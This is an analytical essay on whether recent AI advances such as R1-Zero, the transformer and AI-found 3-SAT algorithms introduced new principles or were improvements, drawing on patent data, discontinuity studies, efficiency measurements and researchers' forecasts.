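The purpose is to get a language model to solve problems in mathematics, programming and science. Earlier models learned to reason mainly by imitating solutions that people had written, and users could help by telling the model to think step by step. For an experimental model called R1-Zero, DeepSeek started with a model trained on ordinary text and skipped the stage of imitating worked solutions. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a program checked whether the final result was correct and in the right format. Training then made the tokens in an answer more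 or less probable according to its advantage:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of 16 answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, their scores are equal, so the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

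During this training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the model gave its most common answer from several attempts. The model's answers also became much longer, and it began to check its own steps and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how. We can't tell from the gains whether the training created these habits or made existing ones more common. The model could solve about one problem in six beforehand, and the internet has plenty of text in which people correct themselves.

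R1-Zero exploits the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. LeCun traces the idea of generating candidates and selecting the best to the 1960s, and Google's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero had already learned from whether they won. R1-Zero's training formula came from a 2024 paper that simplified a 2017 method. Developers had used reinforcement learning on language models for years, mostly with scores based on human preferences.

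It is therefore debatable whether the principle was new to the purpose. If the purpose is to make a language model solve problems, learning from checked attempts is a different principle from learning by imitation. But the formula's 2024 source was already about mathematical reasoning in language models, so R1-Zero wasn't the first to train a language model this way. R1-Zero was distinctive because it left out human demonstrations, much as the transformer left out recurrence. DeepSeek's researchers had guessed that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

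By Vincenti's test, R1-Zero was partly radical. Its designers knew how to do reinforcement learning, and o1 had already shown that a similar approach could work, but they didn't know whether it would work without demonstrations. The team that built o1 presumably had less to go on, though it has published too little for outsiders to be sure.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples at the start of training and a reward for sticking to one language, which slightly lowered performance. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek then put together about 800,000 more training examples from the model's own best answers and other material. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. These additions, made within a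 few months of the first version, are structural deepening.

### The verdicts

| Change | Purpose and level | New principle (Arthur) | Radical design (Vincenti) | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | Naming objects in photographs | No | Mostly not for its designers, but yes for most of the field | Yes |
| Diffusion, 2015 | Generating images | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diffusion, 2020 | Generating images | No | Yes, in its arrangement | Yes |
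| Transformer, 2017 | Relating the words in a text | Probably, though memory networks came close | Yes | Yes |
| Transformer, 2017 | Predicting the next token | No | No | Yes |
| R1-Zero, 2025 | Teaching a language model to solve checkable problems | Debatable | Partly | Yes |
| R1-Zero, 2025 | Training a network by reinforcement | No | No | Yes |

Under the combination view, every change in the table counts as a new combination. That is correct, but it doesn't distinguish the diffusion model of 2015 from a routine improvement.

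Arthur's and Vincenti's tests mostly agree, but they clearly disagree on the diffusion work of 2020. Arthur's test is whether the principle was new, and this one was five years old, while Vincenti's is how much the designers could take for granted, which was very little. The disagreement doesn't come from a difference in level or from disputed facts, since both tests concern the same purpose and the same published paper.

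The transformer's two rows differ only because they describe it at different levels, and the same is true of R1-Zero's. Two people could agree about everything that happened in 2017 even if one calls the transformer a breakthrough in processing language and the other calls it a better part for a next-token predictor. Whether memory networks already had the transformer's principle depends on how the principle is worded, and no experiment would settle it.

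A few of the open questions are factual. OpenAI's records could show what the designers of o1 expected. Researchers could also give a 2017-style recurrent network the transformer's residual connections, normalization and computing budget, and test how well it translates. That would show how much removing recurrence helped, but it wouldn't change Arthur's verdict, because his criterion doesn't depend on performance.

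The choice of level also determines how many new ideas someone counts in this period. For the more specific purposes in the table, two or three of the four changes brought a new principle. If the purpose is to get a machine to learn from data and the principle is to adjust a neural network by gradient descent, none did.

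## Whether new principles bring larger gains than improvements

Even if everyone agreed on which changes introduced a new principle, the distinction might have little practical use. Someone deciding which research to fund wants to know how much a change will achieve, how soon, and how likely it is to fail. Arthur admits that his criterion doesn't measure importance. He calls Watt's condenser an improvement, yet The New Atlantis' *The Most Useful Man Who Ever Lived* reports that it roughly doubled the efficiency of Newcomen's engine. This is only one example, though, and new principles may still usually bring larger gains.

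### Patents with unfamiliar parts

Lee Fleming used American patents to study the related question of what happens when inventors work with unfamiliar components or combinations of components (*Recombinant uncertainty in technological search*, 2001). He measured an invention's usefulness by how often later patents cited it. His statistical model estimated both the average number of citations and how widely the number varied.

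New components and new combinations led to inventions that were less useful on average. New combinations also made the results more variable, with more failures and more breakthroughs. The pattern for components was less simple, because heavy reuse of a component eventually increased the variation too.

Inventions with new combinations can produce more breakthroughs even if their average is lower. In a made-up example, suppose that of 100 inventions with familiar combinations, 90 get 5 citations each and the other 10 get 10 each, for an average of 5.5. Of 100 with new combinations, 95 get 2 citations each and the other 5 get 50 each, for an average of 4.4. A company that can afford only one project should choose a familiar combination, but a funder who can support hundreds and cares mainly about the best few should choose new ones.

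Fleming's result is only indirect evidence about new principles, because an unfamiliar combination can use an old principle. Patents also leave out projects that failed before producing anything to patent, so the citations probably understate the risk of trying unfamiliar things.

It is also unclear whether people who want a breakthrough should search far from their own field. *The double-edged sword of recombination* presents arguments on both sides. People who stay in a narrow field may get locked into one way of thinking, but finding the openings for a breakthrough may require searching that field closely.

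### Jumps in technological trends

Performance records measure the size of a change more directly than citations do. *Discontinuous progress investigation*, by the research group AI Impacts (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), looked for sudden jumps in such records. It measured each jump as the number of years that progress at the earlier rate would have taken to produce it, minus the years that had actually passed. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new machine now reaches 800, it has made 100 years' worth of progress in 5 years, which is a discontinuity of 95 years.

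AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found at least one discontinuity of 10 years or more in 20 of them, and at least one of 100 years or more in 15. Many of these discontinuities were in trends too irregular to extrapolate with confidence. Only ten events caused a discontinuity of at least 100 years that was also a clear break from the earlier trend.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, summarizes those ten events. Neither Grace nor AI Impacts sorted them by Arthur's test, so the last column here is the present author's own classification:

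| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | New principle for the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | No, piled stone |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | No, a much larger iron ship |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of messages across the Atlantic | 2,085 | Yes, electricity instead of ships |
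| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of messages across the Atlantic | 1,335 | No, a better cable |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | No, a very large gun |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 | Yes, wings instead of ships |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 | No, a longer suspension bridge |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | Yes, nuclear instead of chemical energy |
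| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 | Yes, a rocket instead of an airplane |
| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 | No, a variant of a 1986 material |

So four of the ten came with a new principle, but three of those four count only if the purpose is defined as crossing the Atlantic. Telegraph lines already ran across land, airplanes had been flying for 16 years, and Germany had fired V-2 rockets at London. If the purposes are sending messages, traveling and delivering weapons over any distance, only the atomic bomb came with a new principle.

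In superconductors, an improvement brought a larger gain than the discovery it built on. The first cuprate superconductor, found in 1986, brought a gain equal to 26 years of progress at the earlier rate, and a variant found a year later brought a gain equal to 140 years.

Some new principles also arrived without a large jump. Penicillin didn't cause a drop in American syphilis deaths equal to even 10 years of earlier progress. Optical fiber carries signals as light instead of electric current, but AI Impacts found no such jump in telecommunications, measured as bandwidth times distance. AlexNet, which looks like an improvement by Arthur's test, didn't cause one in image recognition either, at least compared with the previous two years of the contest.

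These counts can't show how often a new principle leads to a jump, because the trends aren't a random sample. AI Impacts (2019) started from about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been discontinuous. To estimate the odds, someone would have to list new principles without regard to their success, then see what happened to each.

Whether a large jump appears depends at least as much on what is measured as on the kind of change. Jumps equal to a century or more of progress at the earlier rate appeared in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the 6 that tracked how well a product did its job. People can build a very large ship if they are willing to pay for it. The atomic bomb greatly increased the energy an explosive releases for its weight, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that it lowered the cost of a given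 amount of explosive power.

### Dividing up the progress of language models

AI researchers often measure an improvement by how much computation it saves. If a new method reaches the same error with a tenth of the computation, its gain is 10×. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computation needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. They also cite Katja Grace's earlier survey of algorithms for tasks such as chess and Go, which found that improvements were mostly small and formed a fairly smooth curve over the years.

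For language models, Anson Ho and others (2024) analysed published results and estimated a 22,000× gain between 2012 and 2023. Nobody had shown which changes produced it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out by training small models with old and new parts.

They began with a transformer of 3.6 million weights, replaced one part at a time, and compared how much computation each version needed to reach an error of 5.3. These were very weak models, since a model with that error gives the right next token a probability of about 0.5%. A newer way of encoding word order cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer function for transforming each unit's sum cut it by a factor of 1.17. Normalizing the numbers before each layer's calculation, instead of after it, cut the computation by a factor of 1.87. Changing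 the schedule for the size of the gradient descent steps made less than 5% difference.

Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four old parts. Multiplying the separate gains from the four modern parts predicted that the modern transformer would be about 3.5 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare this to a Model T engine, which might do worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. An old part can look especially bad when everything around it was designed for its replacement. So even at a single scale, it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from each part.

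Next they compared transformers with LSTMs, the main type of recurrent network before 2017. They trained models of up to 29 million weights, fitted a scaling law to each design, and extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2023, which used about 10²² arithmetic operations:

| Change | Gain at the scale of 2023 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
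| Smaller changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply in this calculation. The transformer's share is log 352 / log 3,360 = 0.72. The paper's abstract gives a total of 6,930×, but both totals are well below 22,000×. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data or many small innovations they didn't measure could explain the difference.

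The second row is about how to divide a computing budget between model size and training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule that with ten times as much computation, a model should be about 5.4 times as large and trained on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that it should be about 2.8 times as large, with 3.5 times as much text. The gain is calculated from a formula rather than measured in new training runs. The change involves no new principle or component. It resembles the propeller tests at Stanford, yet its gain is larger than that of all the smaller changes combined.

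The smaller changes include mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Gundlach and colleagues credit these models with a 2× gain, a figure they took from other studies. That leaves only about 1.3× for everything else in the row.

### Why the transformer's share grows with scale

If two designs always differed by the same factor, a small experiment would be enough to measure it. But the error of a transformer falls faster with added computation than the error of an LSTM. The scaling laws in the study have the form

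error − 1.9 = A × C⁻ᵇ

where C is the amount of computation. The 1.9 is the error that would remain with unlimited computation, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponent b is 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

The transformer needs about 1,700 times as much computation (2^(1/0.093)) to halve the avoidable part of its error, and the LSTM needs about 31,000 times as much (2^(1/0.067)). Each halving therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage in computation by about 18, even though neither design changes.

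At about 10¹⁵ operations, all the tested changes together, including the transformer, gave a gain of only 7.9×. Someone who measured the transformer at that scale could have mistaken it for a moderately useful improvement. The retro transformer's exponent, 0.089, was close to the modern transformer's, so the smaller changes tested gave about the same gain at every scale. Their share of the total gain shrank as the transformer's gain grew with scale.

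This also means that measured progress can continue after researchers stop inventing. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers who train the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer with more computation each year. Its efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while its gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2×, by their estimate. A steady rate of progress therefore doesn't show whether researchers keep having new ideas or keep getting more out of the transformer, which was introduced in 2017.

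### How reliable are the shares?

The LSTMs in the study used less than about 10¹⁷ operations, so the results for 2023 extrapolate roughly 100,000-fold beyond that scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds the argument about scale fairly persuasive but calls this extrapolation heroic. The dependence on scale might change at larger scales. In their sensitivity analysis, Gundlach and colleagues held the curves to their measured results at 10¹⁶ operations and made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger. The total gain then ranged from 485× to 35,860×.

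Researchers have also studied how to scale LSTMs much less than how to scale transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that more tuning might narrow the gap. Like the 2017 translation results, the 352× figure comes from comparing whole designs, so it doesn't separate the effect of the transformer's attention from that of the parts it took from earlier models.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* raises a different objection, that the study understates the gain from mixture-of-experts models. It cites one estimate of 7× at 10²² operations and another of 20× at 10²⁰, with gains that keep growing. Replacing the study's 2× with 7× would lower the transformer's share from 72% to about 63%, which would still be by far the largest.

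The results are very different for another period and another measure. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using one published recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. All the recipes used transformers, so the comparison excluded the switch from LSTMs. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of prediction error, because error on one collection of text isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different text.

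At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data gave a gain of 12× and the newer recipes 3.7×. The 2019 data was web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while the 2025 data came from much more of the web and was filtered by a trained classifier. Again the gains didn't fully multiply. According to the yearly rate Patel and Han report, the newest recipe and data together gave about 15×, not 12 × 3.7 = 44×.

Patel and Han warn that data filtering may matter less for large models, which can learn from a lot of mediocre text without running out of capacity. They also think the newer recipes were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible. A change that stops a large run from failing can be essential and still show almost no gain in a small experiment.

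Others have reached similar conclusions from indirect evidence. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, also credits data with most of the measured gains, though he thinks algorithmic changes have recently begun to matter more. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, guesses that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer, amount to less than 10×. As a check, he considers a small model that matches GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 model) at about one six-hundredth of its training cost. He suggests the 600× reduction came from factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for software optimization and 8 for better data. Many other sets of factors would also multiply to 600, and Byrnes says he has no experience training language models.

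None of these estimates properly covers reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning improved models about as much as 10× more training computation would have, though it also requires much more computation whenever someone uses the model. They leave reinforcement learning out of their total.

### Size, speed and risk

New principles don't reliably bring larger gains than improvements. In the historical trends, most of the largest clear jumps came from improvements. In language models, the largest measured gain came with what was probably a new principle, but this is a single case and its size depends on an extrapolation. Between 2019 and 2025, better data, which needed no new principle, apparently brought larger gains than changes to the models, at least for small models.

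New principles may have more effect on the speed of later progress. AI Impacts found that the land speed record had been rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year, and that the rate reached 164 soon after the first jet-propelled car. The transformer's steeper scaling law has a similar effect, though the gain comes only as people add computation. Using figures from the first version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought calculates a gain of 21,400× from 2017 to 2025 with the actual growth in computing power, but only 155× with computation held at 10¹⁸ operations. For this reason, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects the usual model, in which an algorithm's quality simply multiplies the available computation.

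The best evidence on risk comes from Fleming's patent data, which suggest that unfamiliar combinations fail more often. The studies of language models can't confirm this, because they measure changes that researchers had already adopted. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may depend on finding fundamentally new architectures rather than refining existing ones. The transformer shows how much such a search can yield when it succeeds. Judging whether the search is worthwhile would also require counting the new architectures that researchers tried and abandoned, including any tested only at a scale too small to show an advantage.

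## Forecasts that count the new ideas AI still needs

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about how suddenly machines might overtake people. They disagreed partly about where progress in AI comes from. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights could make an enormous difference. He pointed out that a human brain has much the same design as a chimpanzee's, yet only people have been to the Moon. Hanson thought that most innovation consists of many small improvements, and that a capable mind needs a large stock of knowledge and specialized tools that no single insight would supply.

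Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the subject in 2017, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any earlier program by playing only against itself. Yudkowsky took the simplicity of its design as evidence for his side. Hanson replied that simple, general tools had often done well at narrow tasks, and that one more example was little evidence of how many such tools a broadly capable machine would need.

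Both sides can also cite the transformer, Yudkowsky's because it accounts for a large share of the measured gain in efficiency, and Hanson's because it combined older parts.

### What LeCun thinks is missing

In his 2026 conversation with Manyika, Yann LeCun says AI still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs", although he has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain. Many people in the field, he says, believe they already have the right paradigm and only need to scale it up.

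His aim is the kind of intelligence found in both animals and people, which includes understanding the physical world and planning in unfamiliar situations. He thinks a system needs a world model for this, which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. The system could then search for a series of actions that leads to its goal.

LeCun doesn't think developers can get a good world model by training a network to predict video the way language models predict text. A language model can assign a probability to each of, say, 100,000 possible tokens. A small color picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers, each with 256 possible values. The number of possible pictures therefore has more than 470,000 digits, and no program could list a probability for each picture.

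That argument is incomplete, because there are also far too many possible books to list, and language models handle this by predicting one token at a time. LeCun says people have tried the same approach with video, cutting images into small squares and treating each square like a word, and that it doesn't work very well. So his case depends partly on an experimental result that later experiments could change.

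He proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network, the encoder, turns each input into a shorter description that can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. A second network predicts the next description instead of the next picture. The main difficulty is preventing "collapse" during training. If the encoder describes every picture as a row of zeros, the second network can predict the next description perfectly without having learned anything.

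If the purpose is to predict what happens in a video, predicting a learned description of the video could count as a different principle from predicting its pixels. But a JEPA is still a neural network that learns from data, and Christiano counted changes of architecture and objective as details. LeCun could therefore be right that AI needs breakthroughs, and the kind of machine he wants could still be prosaic AI.

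LeCun's claim about large language models (LLMs) has a similar problem. He says they don't search for solutions, and that systems that generate many answers and pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs". If such a system learned to plan as well as an animal, he could say it wasn't a pure LLM. The claim is testable only if he says beforehand which additions to an LLM are allowed.

### Three other forecasts

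Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that reaching artificial general intelligence might take one or two more breakthroughs. He wants a system with all the mental abilities that people have, including the ability to invent.

Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI was returning to an age of research, now with very large computers. He complained mainly that models generalize much worse than people, who can learn a new skill from little experience.

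Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, was more optimistic about present methods. He told Patel in May 2025 that he thought existing algorithms could automate white-collar work even if algorithmic progress stopped, provided developers collected enough of the right data.

These forecasts have different purposes and would fail in different ways. The forecasters didn't propose the tests in the last column themselves:

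| Forecaster | Purpose | What has to change | What would count against the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Understanding the physical world and planning in it | What the network predicts, and how it searches | A token predictor handles unfamiliar physical tasks as well as an animal |
| Hassabis | Everything a human mind can do | One or two things, possibly | Many further breakthroughs arrive and the goal is still far away |
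| Sutskever | Learning from as little experience as a person needs | The way models learn | Larger models trained in the present way need no more examples than people |
| Douglas | Doing office work | Only the training data | Developers collect extensive data on a job and models still can't do it |

Sutskever and Douglas could both be right. A model might learn an accountant's job from a million examples, which would fit Douglas's view, and still learn far less efficiently than a trainee accountant. Hassabis's forecast is the hardest to test, because "might" allows for no breakthroughs at all and he doesn't say what counts as one.

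### Different words for the same events

Suppose two forecasters both expect that by 2032 a transformer that keeps adjusting its weights while it works will be able to do any job people do at a computer. One calls learning on the job a new idea, and the other calls it engineering. As in the imagined bet from 2016, they disagree only about what counts as a new idea, so they have no event to bet on.

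People can also agree on the number of missing ideas and expect very different events. Estimating the timing requires the rate at which ideas arrive as well as their number. If k ideas are missing and researchers find r of them a year on average, the average wait is k/r years. Someone who thinks two ideas are missing and one arrives every two years expects to wait four years. Someone who thinks only one is missing, but that such ideas take eight years each, expects to wait eight. If ideas arrive at random at these rates, the chance of having all of them within five years is about 71% for the first person, who thinks more ideas are missing, and 46% for the second.

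A forecaster who estimates the rate of new ideas from history has to count past ideas at the same level of generality as the ones AI still needs. Of the four well-known changes in AI between 2012 and 2025, two or three brought a new principle for a specific purpose, or about one every four to seven years. If only a replacement for neural networks trained by gradient descent counts, none of the four qualifies, and the period gives no rate.

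The rate of discovery could also change if AI systems started finding the new ideas themselves. A forecaster who was right that AI still needs a new principle might then be wrong to expect a long delay.

### A model of machines that search combinations

*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) presents a model of economic growth in which AI helps researchers find useful combinations of existing knowledge. Its examples include Atomwise, a company that uses deep learning to predict which molecules might make good drugs.

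In the model, the world has A ideas and each researcher has access to A^φ of them, where φ is between 0 and 1. If A is 100 and φ is 0.5, a researcher has access to 10 ideas. Each idea can be in a combination or out of it, so 10 ideas have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. (This includes single ideas and the empty combination.) The number of discoveries a researcher makes from Z possible combinations is proportional to

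(Z^θ − 1) / θ

Here θ measures how well researchers can turn a growing number of combinations into discoveries. As θ approaches zero, the formula approaches the natural logarithm of Z. With φ at 0.5 and the constant of proportionality at 1, it gives:

| Ideas in the world | Ideas per researcher | Combinations | Discoveries if θ = 0 | If θ = 0.1 | If θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,024 | 6.9 | 10 | 62 |
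| 400 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 13.9 | 30 | 2,046 |

Four times as many ideas double a researcher's discoveries if θ is zero, but multiply them by 33 if θ is 0.5.

AI search tools that find relevant papers raise φ, while AI tools that predict which combinations will work, such as Atomwise's, raise θ. According to Agrawal and colleagues, a higher φ permanently raises the economic growth rate. If researchers never duplicate each other's work, the long-run growth rate is n/(1 − φ), where n is the population growth rate. With n at 1%, increasing φ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises long-run growth from 2% to 2.5%.

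A higher θ gives only a temporary boost, because the model assumes that the number of combinations eventually overwhelms any search technology and θ falls back to zero. If θ stayed even slightly above zero, growth would eventually accelerate without limit. Agrawal and colleagues like this assumption partly because it avoids that outcome, which no reasonable growth model could handle. So the model doesn't show that the boost from AI must fade.

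The paper also suggests how AI might find things that people miss. An innovator who starts from a known combination of 20 ideas and changes one element at a time has only 20 neighbors to try, out of about a million combinations. The propeller tests at Stanford were a local search of this kind. A tool that can predict the value of distant combinations would widen the search, and one of those combinations might be a new principle.

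But the model treats every discovery as an addition to the same stock, so it can't represent a single missing principle that everything else needs in order to work. It also omits limits on testing, the main constraint in Weitzman's model. If the missing principle depends on an unknown effect, a machine that predicts the value of combinations of known ideas may have nothing to base its prediction on.

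### The 3-SAT algorithm

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a hypothesis that computer scientists had relied on since 1999. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false values can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables, such as "x or y or not z." With n variables, there are 2ⁿ ways to assign the values. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) mentions a 1985 algorithm that needs about 1.618ⁿ steps. For 100 variables, that is about 10²¹ steps, compared with about 10³⁰ for trying every assignment, but the number of steps still grows exponentially.

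The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed, said that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Better algorithms could reduce the exponent, but only down to a fixed fraction of n. The new algorithms have no such floor. Their exponent is at most proportional to

n × log log n / √(log n)

If the constant of proportionality is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent is 0.75n for 2⁶⁴ variables, 0.5n for 2²⁵⁶ and 0.31n for 2¹⁰²⁴. The exponent keeps falling as a fraction of n, but extremely slowly.

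According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's algorithm on October 16 with "no human input." The model wrote 14 million tokens, about as much text as a hundred long books. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The result also has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

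*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains that the algorithm counts a formula's solutions by turning the formula into a network in which every pair of nodes shares a string of bits. Roughly, each node checks some of the formula's conditions, and each string carries the values that its two nodes have to agree on. Each node has a table with a number for every combination of strings it might receive. The algorithm has to multiply the nodes' numbers together for every possible choice of strings and add up the products.

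It avoids going through all the choices by rewriting the tests of whether two nodes agree. The simplest example of such rewriting is a test of whether two bits a and b are equal:

½ + ½ × (−1)ᵃ × (−1)ᵇ

This is 1 if the bits are equal and 0 if they aren't. The test involves both bits, but each of the two terms splits into a part for a and a part for b, which a program can handle separately. Anthropic's algorithm uses more elaborate sums, with plus and minus signs, and chooses them so that each term can be computed efficiently in some order. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats this on the smaller network.

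Each additional level of this process squares the number of nodes handled and divides the running-time exponent per shared bit by √2. In an idealized case that starts with 2 nodes and an exponent of 1, the exponent is 0.71 for 4 nodes, 0.5 for 16, 0.35 for 256 and 0.25 for 65,536. The exponent equals 1/√(log₂ K), where K is the number of nodes, which is why the running time contains the square root of a logarithm.

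### Known techniques or a new principle?

Many of the parts were old. Anthropic's paper lists 92 references, including earlier work on networks of tables and on the octonions, a number system from the 1840s. Both companies' algorithms also use sparsification, which replaces a formula that has many conditions with a collection of formulas that have fewer. Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis that these algorithms refuted, had developed sparsification with Francis Zane. Shiva Kintali's simplified version of OpenAI's proof, which Cook quotes, "combines sparsification, bounded occurrences, spectral replacement, and rational interpolation."

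Majdoddin asks whether Anthropic's method is new or a disguised form of two known ones. The first rewrites the whole calculation as a sum of very simple products. The second keeps a single network and merges its tables in a fixed order. Anthropic's algorithm uses a sum of networks and merges each in its own order, and both older methods are special cases of it.

Majdoddin proves that the combination is no faster than the older methods for a network of three tables, but it is faster for four. With four tables, if each shared string has N possible values, both older methods need at least about N⁴ steps, while the combination needs about N^3.93 with the best current methods for multiplying matrices. The gain is small, about 40% fewer steps when N is 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

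The algorithm is therefore a combination, and there is a good case that it also uses a new principle, in Arthur's sense, for computing these networks. But if the principle is described more coarsely, as rewriting a hard sum into easier ones, it is very old. The same difficulty arose with the quartz clock, and it remains when the inventor is a machine.

Two companies' systems refuted the hypothesis in the same month, which looks like one of Ogburn's multiple discoveries. The timing suggests that the necessary parts were already available, although people had known most of them for years without finding the algorithm. The two discoveries may be less independent than they look, since both models were presumably trained on much of the same mathematical literature.

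The algorithms aren't yet practical for solving actual 3-SAT problems. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, Majdoddin improved Anthropic's algorithm so that it beats the best older methods from about 2⁴²⁰ clauses instead of 2³³⁸⁵⁸, but the observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. He also proves that, for 3-SAT in general, no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can gain anything below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Improving the parts of such an algorithm can't remove that limit, so a practical version would need a different method.

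The theoretical consequences may also be smaller than they first seemed. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many results based on the hypothesis still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under a weaker hypothesis from 1990 that the new algorithms don't contradict.

### Would a missing principle stop an AI inventor?

In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described what the refutation proved but didn't say whether its technique was new. A week later, in the same publication's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admitted that in 2022 he hadn't imagined AI would be finding proofs within five years. He still believed that settling P versus NP would take new techniques "that AI won't come up with on its own." P versus NP asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem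 whose solutions they can quickly check.

An AI system that settled the problem by itself would refute Fortnow's forecast, but the forecast may not be about AI in particular. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he says he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine," because nobody has a good approach. A reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months. The reader added that someone a few hundred years ago could have been just as pessimistic about Kepler's conjecture on packing spheres, since a proof has to rule out every possible arrangement, and that mathematicians eventually proved it with techniques that didn't exist when Kepler made it.

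The refutation is also a success selected from many attempts. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI's release earlier that October solved 372 open problems, under 10% of those the AI had tried. It must therefore have tried more than 3,700. Such a high failure rate is acceptable to someone who can make thousands of attempts and easily recognize the successes.

In Epoch AI's results from November 2026, by contrast, models given research tasks drawn from Epoch's own work reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. This doesn't contradict the 3-SAT result, because a computer can check a proof, but nobody has a program that checks whether a research report contains the most important finding. Reinforcement learning also works best where a program can score the answers. The models may therefore be better at inventing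 in mathematics than in research whose quality people have to judge.

People can still contribute the main ideas when they work with AI. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a simpler proof that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted in November. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively but credit themselves with the main ideas. Majdoddin chose the research questions for his paper, while Claude models searched for and developed the proofs. Neither case shows what the models could have done alone.

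A missing principle for AI would be easier to check than a research report but harder to check than a proof. Someone can train a model with the new method and measure its error, but a small test may miss an advantage that grows with scale, as the transformer's does. An AI system that tried thousands of designs on small models could discard the one that would work best in large models. It would do better if it had a theory of which advantages grow with scale, or enough computing power to test many designs on large models.
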